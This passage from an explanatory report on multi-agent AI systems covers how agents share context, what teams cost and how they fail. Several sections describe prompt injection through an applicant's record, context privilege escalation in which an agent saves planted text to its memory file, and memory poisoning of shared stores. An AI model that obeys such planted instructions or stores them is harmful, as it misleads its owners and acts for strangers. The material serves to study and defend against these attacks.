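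A restarted agent may repeat work that was already done. According to Anthropic, Claude Code automatically restarts a workflow agent whose output has stopped arriving, up to five times. Each new attempt starts from the original prompt without the previous attempt's transcript, but any files the previous attempt changed stay changed. If the messaging agent stalled after posting to Slack but before reporting back, a new attempt might send Julie the summary again. A developer can prevent this by having the software check whether the message has already gone out.

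### Mixing fixed steps with a model's choices

Fourney and colleagues suggested in 2024 that an orchestrator could write its plan as a program and follow it strictly. Claude Code's dynamic workflows, introduced in May 2026, come close to this. Claude writes a script for the task, and ordinary software runs it. The script contains the loops and branches and stores the intermediate results, and only the final answer enters Claude's context. With ordinary sub-agents, Claude decides turn by turn what to start next, and every result enters its context.

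The model therefore makes the main control-flow decisions before the run, and a person can read the script before approving it. The sub-agents still choose their own tool calls. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes scripts that run tens to hundreds of sub-agents in parallel, which would be hard to direct turn by turn.

But a script can have mistakes too. When an agent in a parallel batch fails permanently, the script receives an empty value instead of a result, and Anthropic's sample script drops empty values. If three agents fail in a review of 50 files, the final report could cover only 47 files and not mention the other three unless the script counts them. Anthropic's built-in research workflow handles a similar case better by listing a claim as unverified in its report if the checking agents cannot verify it.

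The software also limits how many agents one run can start. By default, it shows a warning when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or is on course to use more than 1.5 million tokens, but the warning does not pause the run.

Microsoft lets developers combine the two kinds of control. According to *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), all five of its patterns are built on the same graph of steps and connections, and each produces an ordinary workflow that developers can combine with others. In the Magentic pattern, the developer chooses the agents and sets the limits, and the manager agent decides everything else. Microsoft recommends the sequential or concurrent pattern when the workflow should stay deterministic. LangGraph similarly lets developers place a model-directed team inside a fixed workflow.

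For the applicant team, a developer could fix the sequence of query, summary and message in code and leave only the wording to the models. An instruction hidden in an applicant's record then could not add an agent or change the order of the steps. It could still distort the summary, and if the messaging agent could still choose recipients, the instruction could make it send the summary to the wrong person.

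## What the agents share: messages, memory and files

After fixing the order of the steps, a developer still has to decide what each agent reads. The messaging agent in the applicant team could get a two-line summary, the orchestrator's whole conversation, or access to a folder where all three agents keep notes. The choice affects what a run costs, whether the agents' work fits together, and how many agents will read a planted instruction.

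### Six ways to share

| Form | What gets through | What drops out | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full broadcast | Every message, in order | Nothing, until the history outgrows the context | Everyone in the chat |
| Message pool with subscriptions | Messages of the kinds an agent subscribes to | Anything filed under another kind | Every agent that can post |
| Summary at handoff | What the previous agent selected | Details, reasons, failed attempts | The agent handing over |
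| Fresh context for a sub-agent | The task and the sub-agent's own instructions | The main agent's conversation | The main agent, and whoever wrote the sub-agent's instructions |
| Common memory store | Whatever an agent looks up | Entries that no search finds | Every agent with write access, including agents from earlier runs |
| Common files | The work itself | The reasons behind it | Every agent or person with write access |

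AutoGen's group chat sends every message to all the agents and preserves it, but a fact reaches the group only if an agent that knows it brings it up. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents had favoured the wrong option, while facts held by individual agents favoured the right one. Groups running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 voted for the right option about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running on other models. A single agent given all the facts was right almost every time.

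MetaGPT's agents all post to one message pool, but each subscribes only to the documents its role needs. The architect reads the requirements document and can ignore test reports. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a more general version called a message bus, in which a router delivers each message to the agents that subscribe to its topic. Developers can add a new agent without rewiring the others. But a misrouted message may produce no error. If the router files a security alert under the wrong topic, the agent that should investigate it never starts.

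When agents hand off work by summary, each handoff loses more detail. If each summary kept 90% of the details that matter, 73% would remain after three handoffs. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* suggests having a sub-agent save its full output outside the conversation and pass on only a reference to it. In the applicant team, the messaging agent could then read the records itself instead of depending on the orchestrator's summary, but it would also read everything the applicants had written.

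Some systems deliberately limit what agents share. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a customer-support agent diagnosing a technical fault needs to look up an order, but the order history takes up more than 2,000 tokens. A sub-agent reads the history in a separate context and returns only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. This keeps the support agent's context short, which helps because a model's answers can get worse as its context fills with irrelevant text. But the sub-agent has to know which details matter. If the fault turns out to involve an older order that the sub-agent left out, the support agent has to ask again.

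A shared memory store becomes more useful as a project outgrows any one agent's context. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by agents running on Claude. Anthropic reports that in early attempts the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records how each statement depends on smaller ones, so agents can look up which statements are ready to prove. The finished project had 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform.

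*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a repeat with 1,000 agents and no Prove2Me. The agents used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. A general-purpose database can therefore be enough, although this team had a newer model and started with a list of milestones and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof.

A shared store does not coordinate agents by itself. Locks can stop two agents from claiming the same task, but they do not stop agents from replying to each other's notes endlessly. Anthropic recommends explicit stopping conditions for this and other endless loops.

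Common files hold the work itself. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, had 16 agents write a 100,000-line program in one shared codebase. Agents that edit the same files can also get in each other's way. When Anthropic had teams of up to 80 agents build a fantasy game, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often proposed conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still merged most of its changes. (The games were bad with every model.)

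Files also leave out why an agent made a change. Cognition (2026), which makes the coding agent Devin, proposed storing a record of the agents' work alongside the code, partly so that later agents could use it.

### The cost of rereading

In a broadcast chat, each speaker's model reads everything said so far. If there are n messages of m tokens each, the first speaker reads no history, the second reads m tokens and the last reads (n − 1) × m. The total is

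m × n(n − 1) / 2.

If each agent reads all earlier messages before speaking, a conversation of 20 messages of 500 tokens each involves 190 message readings, or 95,000 tokens. If a chat manager also has a model read the same history before picking each speaker, the total doubles to 190,000. Giving each speaker a 1,000-token briefing instead of the history takes 20,000 tokens.

| Turns | Full history | Full history, with a model picking speakers | 1,000-token briefings |
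|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 95,000 | 190,000 | 20,000 |
| 40 | 390,000 | 780,000 | 40,000 |

Doubling the length of the chat roughly quadruples the number of tokens used if agents share the full history, but only doubles it if they share briefings. In a five-turn chat, briefings save tokens only if a model picks the speakers.

These figures leave out the tokens used to write the briefings. Suppose an orchestrator writes all 20 and rereads every earlier briefing and reply each time. Its history grows by 1,500 tokens a turn, so it reads 285,000 tokens in all, more than either kind of broadcast. The saving depends on the orchestrator reading something shorter than the full history. If it kept a 1,000-token ledger and read only that and the latest reply each turn, it would read about 30,000 tokens in all.

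Agents with separate contexts can also use more tokens than a single agent. In Anthropic's tests, teams typically used three to ten times as many for an equivalent task, because of duplicated context, coordination messages and summaries.

Anthropic's *Articles* page lists a November 2026 feature, message threads, that lets an application send a conversation once and then send only what is new, instead of resending the history each time. The model still works from the whole conversation.

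### June 2025: full traces or separate contexts

Sharing less usually saves tokens, but the agents may then produce work that does not fit together. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) makes this its main objection to teams of agents. Yan, who works at Cognition, imagines a main agent that splits the job of copying the video game Flappy Bird between two sub-agents. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and the main agent has to combine the two.

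Yan argued that copying the original request to both sub-agents would not be enough. The main agent may have talked with the user for several turns and called tools before dividing the work, and any detail from those steps could change what a subtask means. Yan's first principle was therefore to share full traces, the complete record of an agent's messages and actions.

Agents that work at the same time can still make conflicting choices even when they share full traces. Both sub-agents can know everything that happened before the split and then choose different visual styles, because neither can see what the other is doing. Yan's second principle was that "actions carry implicit decisions" and conflicting decisions lead to bad results. Yan recommended using a single agent by default. If a task was too long for one context, a separate model could compress the history into its key events and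 decisions, though Yan warned that this was hard to get right.

The next day, Anthropic described a research system that takes the opposite approach. A lead agent plans the search and saves the plan to memory, because its context gets cut off beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts sub-agents that search in parallel, each with its own context. Each reads a lot but returns only the most important findings. Anthropic reported that the system did much better than a single agent on its internal research test.

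Anthropic had problems with miscommunication too. When its lead agent gave short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded by improving the briefings, which now give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

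The two companies disagreed less than this suggests. Anthropic wrote that teams were a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context, and that most coding has fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. Yan thought Claude Code's sub-agents made sense, which at the time usually just answered questions. The main issue is whether one agent's choices constrain another's. Two agents can search different sources independently, but if one draws a bird and the other draws its background, the two drawings have to match.

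Yan and Anthropic differed on whether a good briefing can replace a full trace, and neither post settles the question. Yan argued from an invented example and experience with Cognition's products. Anthropic compared its team of agents with a single agent, but not with a team whose members shared full traces.

### What each company has said since

Yan (2026) partly revised the earlier view in *Multi-Agents*. Cognition now uses teams in which several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. Yan writes that the original objection still holds for agents that all write in parallel.

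One of the new patterns goes against the advice to share context. Cognition's reviewing agent works best when it starts with no context from the agent that wrote the code. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, about 58% of them severe. Yan thinks a clean context helps because models make worse decisions as their context grows, and because a reviewer that has not seen the user's instructions can question them. The coding agent, which knows the instructions, decides which of the reviewer's comments to act on.

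The post gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the coder's context, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Yan also argues that using the same model for both jobs creates less shared bias than one might expect, but the studies of correlated errors are a reason to be cautious about that claim.

Other patterns still call for as much context as possible. When a cheaper model consults a stronger one, Cognition gives the stronger model a copy of the cheaper model's full context. A managing agent tends to delegate work as if its sub-agents already had its context. Sub-agents also do not share discoveries with the rest of the team by default, which Yan attributes to training that never required it.

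Anthropic has become more cautious about splitting work, too. *Building multi-agent systems* advises developers to divide a job by the context each part needs rather than by the type of work. An agent that writes a feature should usually write its tests as well, because its context already includes the reasons for the design. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic makes an exception for a separate agent that only runs tests and checks the result, since it needs little of the history.

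Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advised developers on when to merge sub-agents back into one main agent. The main agent loads knowledge and tools only as it needs them, which Anthropic says can improve quality while cutting cost and delay. According to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), one reason is that every handoff is a summary and loses some information. The German site also reports that one unnamed customer roughly doubled its speed by switching, which is weak evidence.

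Less than three weeks later, Anthropic published the experiment with 1,000 agents. The two pieces of advice are compatible because the proof divides into statements that a computer can check one by one, so an agent can rely on a proved statement without knowing how another agent proved it. Yan had similarly argued in April that the impressive demonstrations with many agents all had a simple test of success, which most real software lacks.

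### How software assembles a context

Even a sub-agent's fresh context contains more than its task, because the harness assembles text from many sources before each call to the model. In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined how 12 harnesses, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, do this. The sources include the user's request, built-in instructions, configuration files, tool descriptions and the results of tool calls, as well as less obvious ones such as a project's folder names and recent notes on code changes.

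The researchers describe each source by its text, the message role the harness gives that text, and its scope, which is how widely the harness uses the source. A web page an agent has just read normally stays in one session. The harness loads a project's memory file, which holds standing notes for the agent, whenever the agent starts in that project, and it loads a user's personal memory file in every project.

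Problems arise when text moves between sources. In what the researchers call context privilege escalation, an attacker's text starts in a source with little authority or a narrow scope and ends up in one with more. An attack on the applicant team might go like this:

1. An applicant plants an instruction in a record. The database agent reads it as a tool message, which has no authority and lasts for one session.
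2. The agent follows the instruction far enough to save some of the text in its memory file.
3. In the next session, the harness loads the memory file and gives it a message role with more authority.
4. The model now reads the applicant's text as guidance from the team's owner.

The applicant doesn't need access to the owner's computer, because the agent does the writing. The model has to make only one mistake, at step 2. After that, its training to respect message roles helps the attacker. At the start of the applicant example, text gained authority when the orchestrator passed it to another agent, but here it gains authority by being stored, which can happen even when an agent works alone.

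In a team of agents, planted text can also spread through the configuration files that define sub-agents. If it reached such a file, it could enter the sub-agent's system prompt and have the same authority as the owner's instructions.

The researchers built working attacks against all 12 harnesses, using models that included GPT-5.5, and found 282 vulnerable sources. This is a count of the possible routes for an attack, not a measure of how often attacks succeed. The researchers reported the attacks to the developers, and some developers, including those of Codex and Gemini CLI, have released new versions to reduce the risk.

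### One bad entry, many readers

An instruction planted in a private briefing directly reaches one agent, while the same text in a broadcast reaches every agent that speaks afterwards. If it enters at turn 3 of a 20-turn chat, the speakers in the 17 later turns read it, and so does any model that chooses who speaks next.

An attacker may need only one agent to follow a planted instruction. If each of 17 speakers had an independent 5% chance of following it, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95^17, or about 58%. However, copies of one model are not independent. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. A planted instruction might therefore fail with every agent or work on many at once.

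A memory store extends the problem beyond a single run, because an agent that starts next month can read an entry written today. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) include memory poisoning among nine categories of threat to teams of agents. They argue that most security frameworks assume that software keeps no memory from one run to the next, and that agents with a shared, lasting memory break this assumption.

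Their survey mentions shared vector databases, which store passages by meaning and return those closest to a query. A bad entry may have no effect until an agent searches for a related topic, which could be weeks later. By then, the agent's owner may have trouble connecting its odd behaviour to the entry.

The survey is evidence of what could go wrong, but the researchers did not measure how often memory poisoning happens or how well it works. They had an AI model generate about 1,700 possible threats, had an expert review them, and organised the results into 193 threats.

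But an example can show the basic mechanism without relying on the survey, and the mechanism doesn't require an attacker. Suppose the database agent wrongly notes that an applicant has already passed an interview. The orchestrator reads the note and leaves the interview out of its plan, and the messaging agent tells Julie that the applicant is ready for an offer. If a model then summarizes the history, the summary may present the claim as fact and omit its source. Deleting the original note would not correct the plan, the summary or the message to Julie.

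## How well teams perform, and how they fail with no attacker

Each extra agent makes a run more expensive and can introduce a mistake like the false interview note. A team is therefore worth building only if it outperforms a single agent given the same resources, but many comparisons give the team more resources.

In June 2025, Anthropic reported that its research system, with a Claude Opus 4 lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by splitting up the search, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

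By Anthropic's own figures, however, an agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic writes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% result is good evidence that a team is a practical way to use more tokens on a question too large for one context, but it doesn't show whether a single agent could have done as well with the same number of tokens.

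### One agent with the whole budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win when budgets are equal. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that a team's agents write after reading C. Because M depends only on C and chance, a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

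I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

I(Y; C) is the mutual information between the answer Y and the context C, or how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. An agent that has C could write the message M itself and then do whatever the team does with it, so the lowest error rate achievable from C is no higher than the lowest achievable from M.

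This guarantee describes what is possible for a single agent that makes perfect use of its context. Real models do worse when a context is long or full of distractions, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up in those conditions. The argument also assumes that the agents add nothing from outside C. Sub-agents that search the web bring in new pages, so the inequality does not settle the board-member case.

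The experiments fit the theory fairly well. Tran and Kiela used four models to compare a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. Each system had the same total number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with the best. At 500 tokens, it answered 39.0% of questions correctly on average, compared with 38.0% for a pair of debating agents and 37.6% for a planner with workers in sequence. At 100 tokens, the debating pair beat the single agent by 37.0% to 29.0%, but the models produced no useful reasoning on so small a budget.

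Equal budgets are hard to enforce, though. When asked to think for longer in a single call, the Gemini 2.5 models produced visible reasoning that stopped well short of the limit. Several shorter calls produced more visible reasoning, so a nominally equal budget could favour the team. The study used models from 2025, and none of its tasks involved tools.

### Gains and losses by type of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested teams on work that does need tools. The revised version covers 260 configurations, drawn from six benchmarks, nine models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and five designs:

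- Single agent.
- Independent: three agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator directs three sub-agents.
- Decentralised: three agents debate for three rounds.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message each other.

All the designs had the same prompts and tools and used an average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. The last two columns of the table show the change relative to the single agent's success rate.

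| Benchmark | Work | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Searching many web pages | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
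| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The average effect of using a team was −0.3% across all the benchmarks and team designs, so whether to use one depends almost entirely on the task. Financial analysis divides well among agents. In one run, one agent read regulatory news, another read company filings, a third assessed the impact on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

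In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe and putting the stone in the crafting grid. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work. The best-scoring team design, the hybrid, still scored 39% below a single agent.

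Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench had only 20 tasks each, which gives a typical margin of error of about 20 percentage points for one model with one design.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding and report that it passes a stricter statistical test that accounts for results from the same benchmark being related (p = 0.004). But that p-value is for a term that shows only that a task's single-agent success rate predicts success on it in general. The term that measures whether a strong single agent reduces the benefit of more agents has a p-value of 0.105 in the same test. The rule may still hold, since six benchmarks give the test little statistical power, and the rule matched 94% of the model-and-benchmark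 pairs on the two software benchmarks. However, the rule is not enough to choose a design. A single agent scored about 35% on both Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, but a centralised team helped greatly on one and hurt on the other.

Larger teams also use more of a fixed budget on coordination. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that on web-development tasks, tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents. The total number of tokens, which the owner pays for, kept rising as the team grew, so eight was not the cheapest size.

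Comparisons of token use can also wrongly favor teams. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single agents used nearly twice as many tokens as teams, but only because they had been given the type of task that uses the most tokens.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) presents a stricter way to match budgets. It counts everything a team's agents write, including hidden reasoning, tool calls and messages to each other, and ends the run when the budget runs out. The limit excludes the tokens that agents read, which the study reports separately. As the broadcast example showed, rereading can be a large part of a team's cost, so two systems with equal budgets under this method can cost very different amounts to run.

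### How errors grow

According to Kim and colleagues, independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralised teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and centralised teams by 4.4. The factor is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in records of the runs. It does not mean that an independent team gives 17 times as many wrong answers.

The difference in final results is much smaller. The researchers divide a team's failure rate by a single agent's and report ratios of about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks on average and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. After the researchers accounted for other design features, the larger amplification factors had no significant effect on performance.

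An orchestrator still seems to catch some kinds of error. In 8.3% of cases, centralised teams failed to use a fact they had already established, compared with 24.1% for independent teams. The independent design is a weak comparison, though, because its aggregator was not allowed to compare answers or take a vote. Adding communication channels did not always help, as coordination failures such as misunderstood messages and clashing assignments affected 12.4% of hybrid runs but only 1.8% of centralised ones.

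### Fourteen failure modes

Researchers often classify such failures with MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which dates from 2025. It has 14 failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
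| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

To test the labels, three people independently applied them to 15 records of runs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, on a scale where 0 means they agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. People can therefore apply the labels consistently, at least to a small sample. However, a consistently applied label may not identify the cause of a failure, and finding which agent was at fault is a harder problem.

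The household assistant in AutoGen's ALFWorld test, which kept repeating an action that could not work, is an example from the first group.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases from the other two groups, in which teams of agents estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one, agents criticised each other's forecasts, and the pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view. The paper classes this as a breakdown in communication between agents. In another, agents worked in sequence, and verification failed because the later ones produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

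A third case fits none of the 14 modes well. The agents read the question differently and so gave different estimates. They then settled on a figure midway between those estimates, which looked like agreement.

### A fact passed along ten times

A simple calculation shows how small losses add up in a long chain. Suppose that each handoff preserves a particular fact with probability 0.95, regardless of what happened at earlier handoffs. The chance that the fact survives ten handoffs is

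0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

If a checker at every handoff detects 80% of losses and restores the missing fact, the chance of losing the fact at any one handoff falls from 5% to 1%. The chance that it survives all ten handoffs rises to 0.99^10, or about 0.90.

A single check of the final report against the original record would do slightly better if it also caught 80% of losses. The fact goes missing in about 40% of runs, and the checker would fail to restore it in a fifth of those, so the final report would include it in about 92% of runs. But the agents working between the loss and the check would have done so without the fact, and restoring it at the end would not undo what they did.

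Longer messages might preserve more, at a price. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) approximates the cost of a chain with L handoffs as

(L + 1)x + 2mL,

where x is the number of tokens each agent spends on its own work and m is the length of a message. The formula counts each message twice because one agent writes it and the next reads it. With ten handoffs, 2,000 tokens of work per agent and 500-token messages, the chain uses 32,000 tokens. Doubling the length of the messages raises that to 42,000.

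Real errors are not independent, so the outcome can be better or worse than calculated. Copies of one model probably tend to omit the same kinds of detail. In the extreme case, every copy would omit the same 5% of facts, so those facts would all be lost at the first handoff and the other 95% would survive to the end.

A checker that runs on the same model is less useful because it may consider the same details unimportant. If it noticed only 20% of losses, a detail's chance of surviving ten handoffs would be 0.96^10, or about 0.66, only slightly better than with no checker. The studies of correlated errors described earlier make this a realistic concern, although they did not measure omissions.

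### One faulty agent

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent in a team unreliable and measured how much the team's performance fell. One method rewrote the agent's instructions so that it did its job but introduced subtle mistakes. The other intercepted the agent's messages and, by default, corrupted a fifth of the lines or sentences in each. The other agents were not told about either change.

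The researchers tested six teams running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two for each of three topologies:

- Linear: each agent passes its work to the next, as in MetaGPT. Performance fell by 23.7%.
- Flat: the agents talk to each other as equals, as in CAMEL. Performance fell by 10.5%.
- Hierarchical: one agent sits above others that also talk among themselves, such as a judge with two debaters. Performance fell by 5.5%.

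Performance fell most in code generation, by 22.6%, and least in translation, by 4.7%. One wrong line can break a program, but a translation may still score well despite a bad phrase.

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' advantage to a senior agent that always received several versions of the answer, because more than one agent had done the same subtask. The linear teams had no second version to compare. Because the experiment tested hierarchy and duplicated work together, it cannot separate their effects, and it does not show that a manager alone makes a team robust.

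*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) found a different order, which suggests that duplication matters more. In one matched set of runs with communication faults, sequential teams failed 94.6% of the time and hierarchical teams 94.7%, but flat teams only 32.1%. When a message failed to arrive, the sequential and hierarchical teams lost their only path for the evidence, but the flat team had already received it through an additional direct link. The flat team's advantage was small if the fault occurred before the evidence reached that link.

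In the applicant team, all the records pass through the orchestrator, whose summary is the messaging agent's only source. If the orchestrator leaves an applicant out of its summary, Julie will not hear about that person, however good the messaging agent is. A second route from the database to the messaging agent would help, but it would also expose that agent to everything the applicants wrote.

Huang and colleagues also tried two remedies. They told each agent that it could challenge the messages it received, and they added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. In the two most vulnerable teams, these remedies together recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. Planted errors sometimes improved results. Corrupted messages raised the debating team's score on judging texts by as much as 12.1% with GPT-3.5, though the largest gain with GPT-4o was 4.2%.

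### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Differing opinions among agents help only if the agents hold on to them. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes the log of seven agents discussing a claim about whether spiders approach people. Four agents started with the right answer and three with the wrong one, all with a confidence between 0.55 and 0.63. Over the next rounds they kept repeating a plausible but weak explanation, that the spiders were heading for the nearest cover. By the third round the group had settled on the wrong answer. The first agent had gone from right with a confidence of 0.63 to wrong with a confidence of 0.80. The agents had received no new evidence and treated each other's agreement as support.

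*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often models adopt a wrong answer from seven peers, and whether it helps if some of those peers are allies who reject it. Model size is given in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model:

| Allies among the seven peers | Small models (up to 4 billion) | Medium models (7–14 billion) | Large models (27 billion or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
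| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Large models conformed less with every added ally. Small and medium models largely stuck with the wrong answer until the allies approached a majority. So one dissenting reviewer may help little in a team of small models. The study had only two small and four large models, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern.

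Conformity also weakens the case for having agents talk to each other. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time, no better than one agent. Discussion can lead independent agents to make the same mistakes, but it can also let a correct minority persuade the majority, which a vote cannot do.

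How much agents gain from discussion depends on whether they voice their disagreement, according to *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026). In the paper's mathematical model, discussion can beat majority voting even when most agents start out wrong, as long as the rate at which they withhold dissent stays below a critical level. Above that level, the advantage shrinks. Estimates from real conversations showed that the agents' instructions changed how often they withheld dissent. A developer can therefore influence that rate through the prompt, or have each agent record its answer before it sees the others'.

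Many failures start when agents first read each other's answers. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed runs in medicine, coding, finance and other fields. Most problems arose from how the agents corrected errors and reached a decision, rather than from isolated mistakes in the first round. They recommend preserving minority views and checking the evidence before the team finalises its answer. Because they studied only failed runs, their data cannot show how often the same kind of discussion corrected a mistake.

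### What better models cure

Some failures occur because a model cannot do what the framework requires. *MASLab* (2025) examined why AgentVerse, a framework that recruits agents for each task, performed badly with a model of 14 billion parameters. On two of three tests, more than half of the failures were format errors, such as listing the recruited agents in the wrong layout. The researchers chose this case because it was an outlier, so the share is not typical. Stronger models follow formats more reliably, and software can reject a malformed reply and ask for another.

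More capable agents also appear to conform less, judging by the results for large models. They appear more likely to share information that only one of them has, too. In Anthropic's voting test, described earlier, groups running on Mythos 5 did far better than groups on other models, but still worse than a single agent with all the facts.

Newer models can still do better in teams, but the gain varies. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, a difference that could easily be chance on 100 questions. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%, though picking the best of four designs after seeing the results favors the teams. The researchers' formula had picked the best design for 87% of the configurations held back from its fitting. It predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three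 newer models, but the hybrid was best for none of them. Better models have also come out since, so a developer would do better to test a single agent and a team on the actual task than to rely on a formula.

Other failures come from how the team is organised. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, a spare route helped with all three model set-ups, unsurprisingly, since no model can use evidence it never receives. In PlanCraft, dividing up a task whose steps depend on each other also lowered the performance of models from all three companies. A more capable orchestrator might decide not to divide such a task, but only if the developer lets it do the work itself.

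A team's organisation also determines which failures are possible. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep a private context, as they would if they belonged to different people. Three of MAST's failure modes (repeating steps, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation) do not arise there because they require a shared process. Failing to ask for clarification becomes more serious, since the missing information may exist only in another agent's context. New failures also appear, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has the ability the task needs.

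## How tools turn messages into actions, and how a team can be hijacked

The failures described so far didn't require an attacker. Deliberate interference can do more harm, because a team's tools can turn a stranger's text into an email, a payment or a running program. An attack can succeed even if only one agent reads the text, because another agent with different tools may act on the first one's report.

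### From a request to an effect

When the messaging agent in the applicant team posts to Slack, its request goes through four stages:

1. Proposal: the model writes a request that names the Slack tool, the recipient and the text. Nothing has happened yet.
2. Check: the software around the model confirms that the tool is on the agent's list and that the request has the right format. It may also apply a rule, such as a list of permitted recipients, or ask a person.
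3. Execution: the software sends the message to Slack along with a credential, such as a secret token that identifies the account behind the call.
4. Result: Slack's confirmation comes back as text. The software adds it to the agent's context and runs the model again.

The credential determines what the call can access. With the human manager's token, the agent can post wherever the manager can. If the agent instead has its own account with access to one channel, the same request fails everywhere else. Slack can verify the token but does not receive the conversation that led to the call, so Stage 2 is the last point at which the request can be compared with what the manager asked for. A simple harness checks only the tool's name and the format at that stage.

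Tools let agents act on the outside world, but stage 4 also lets outside text reach the agents. If a tool returns a web page or an applicant's record, a stranger's words enter the context the model uses to write its next request.

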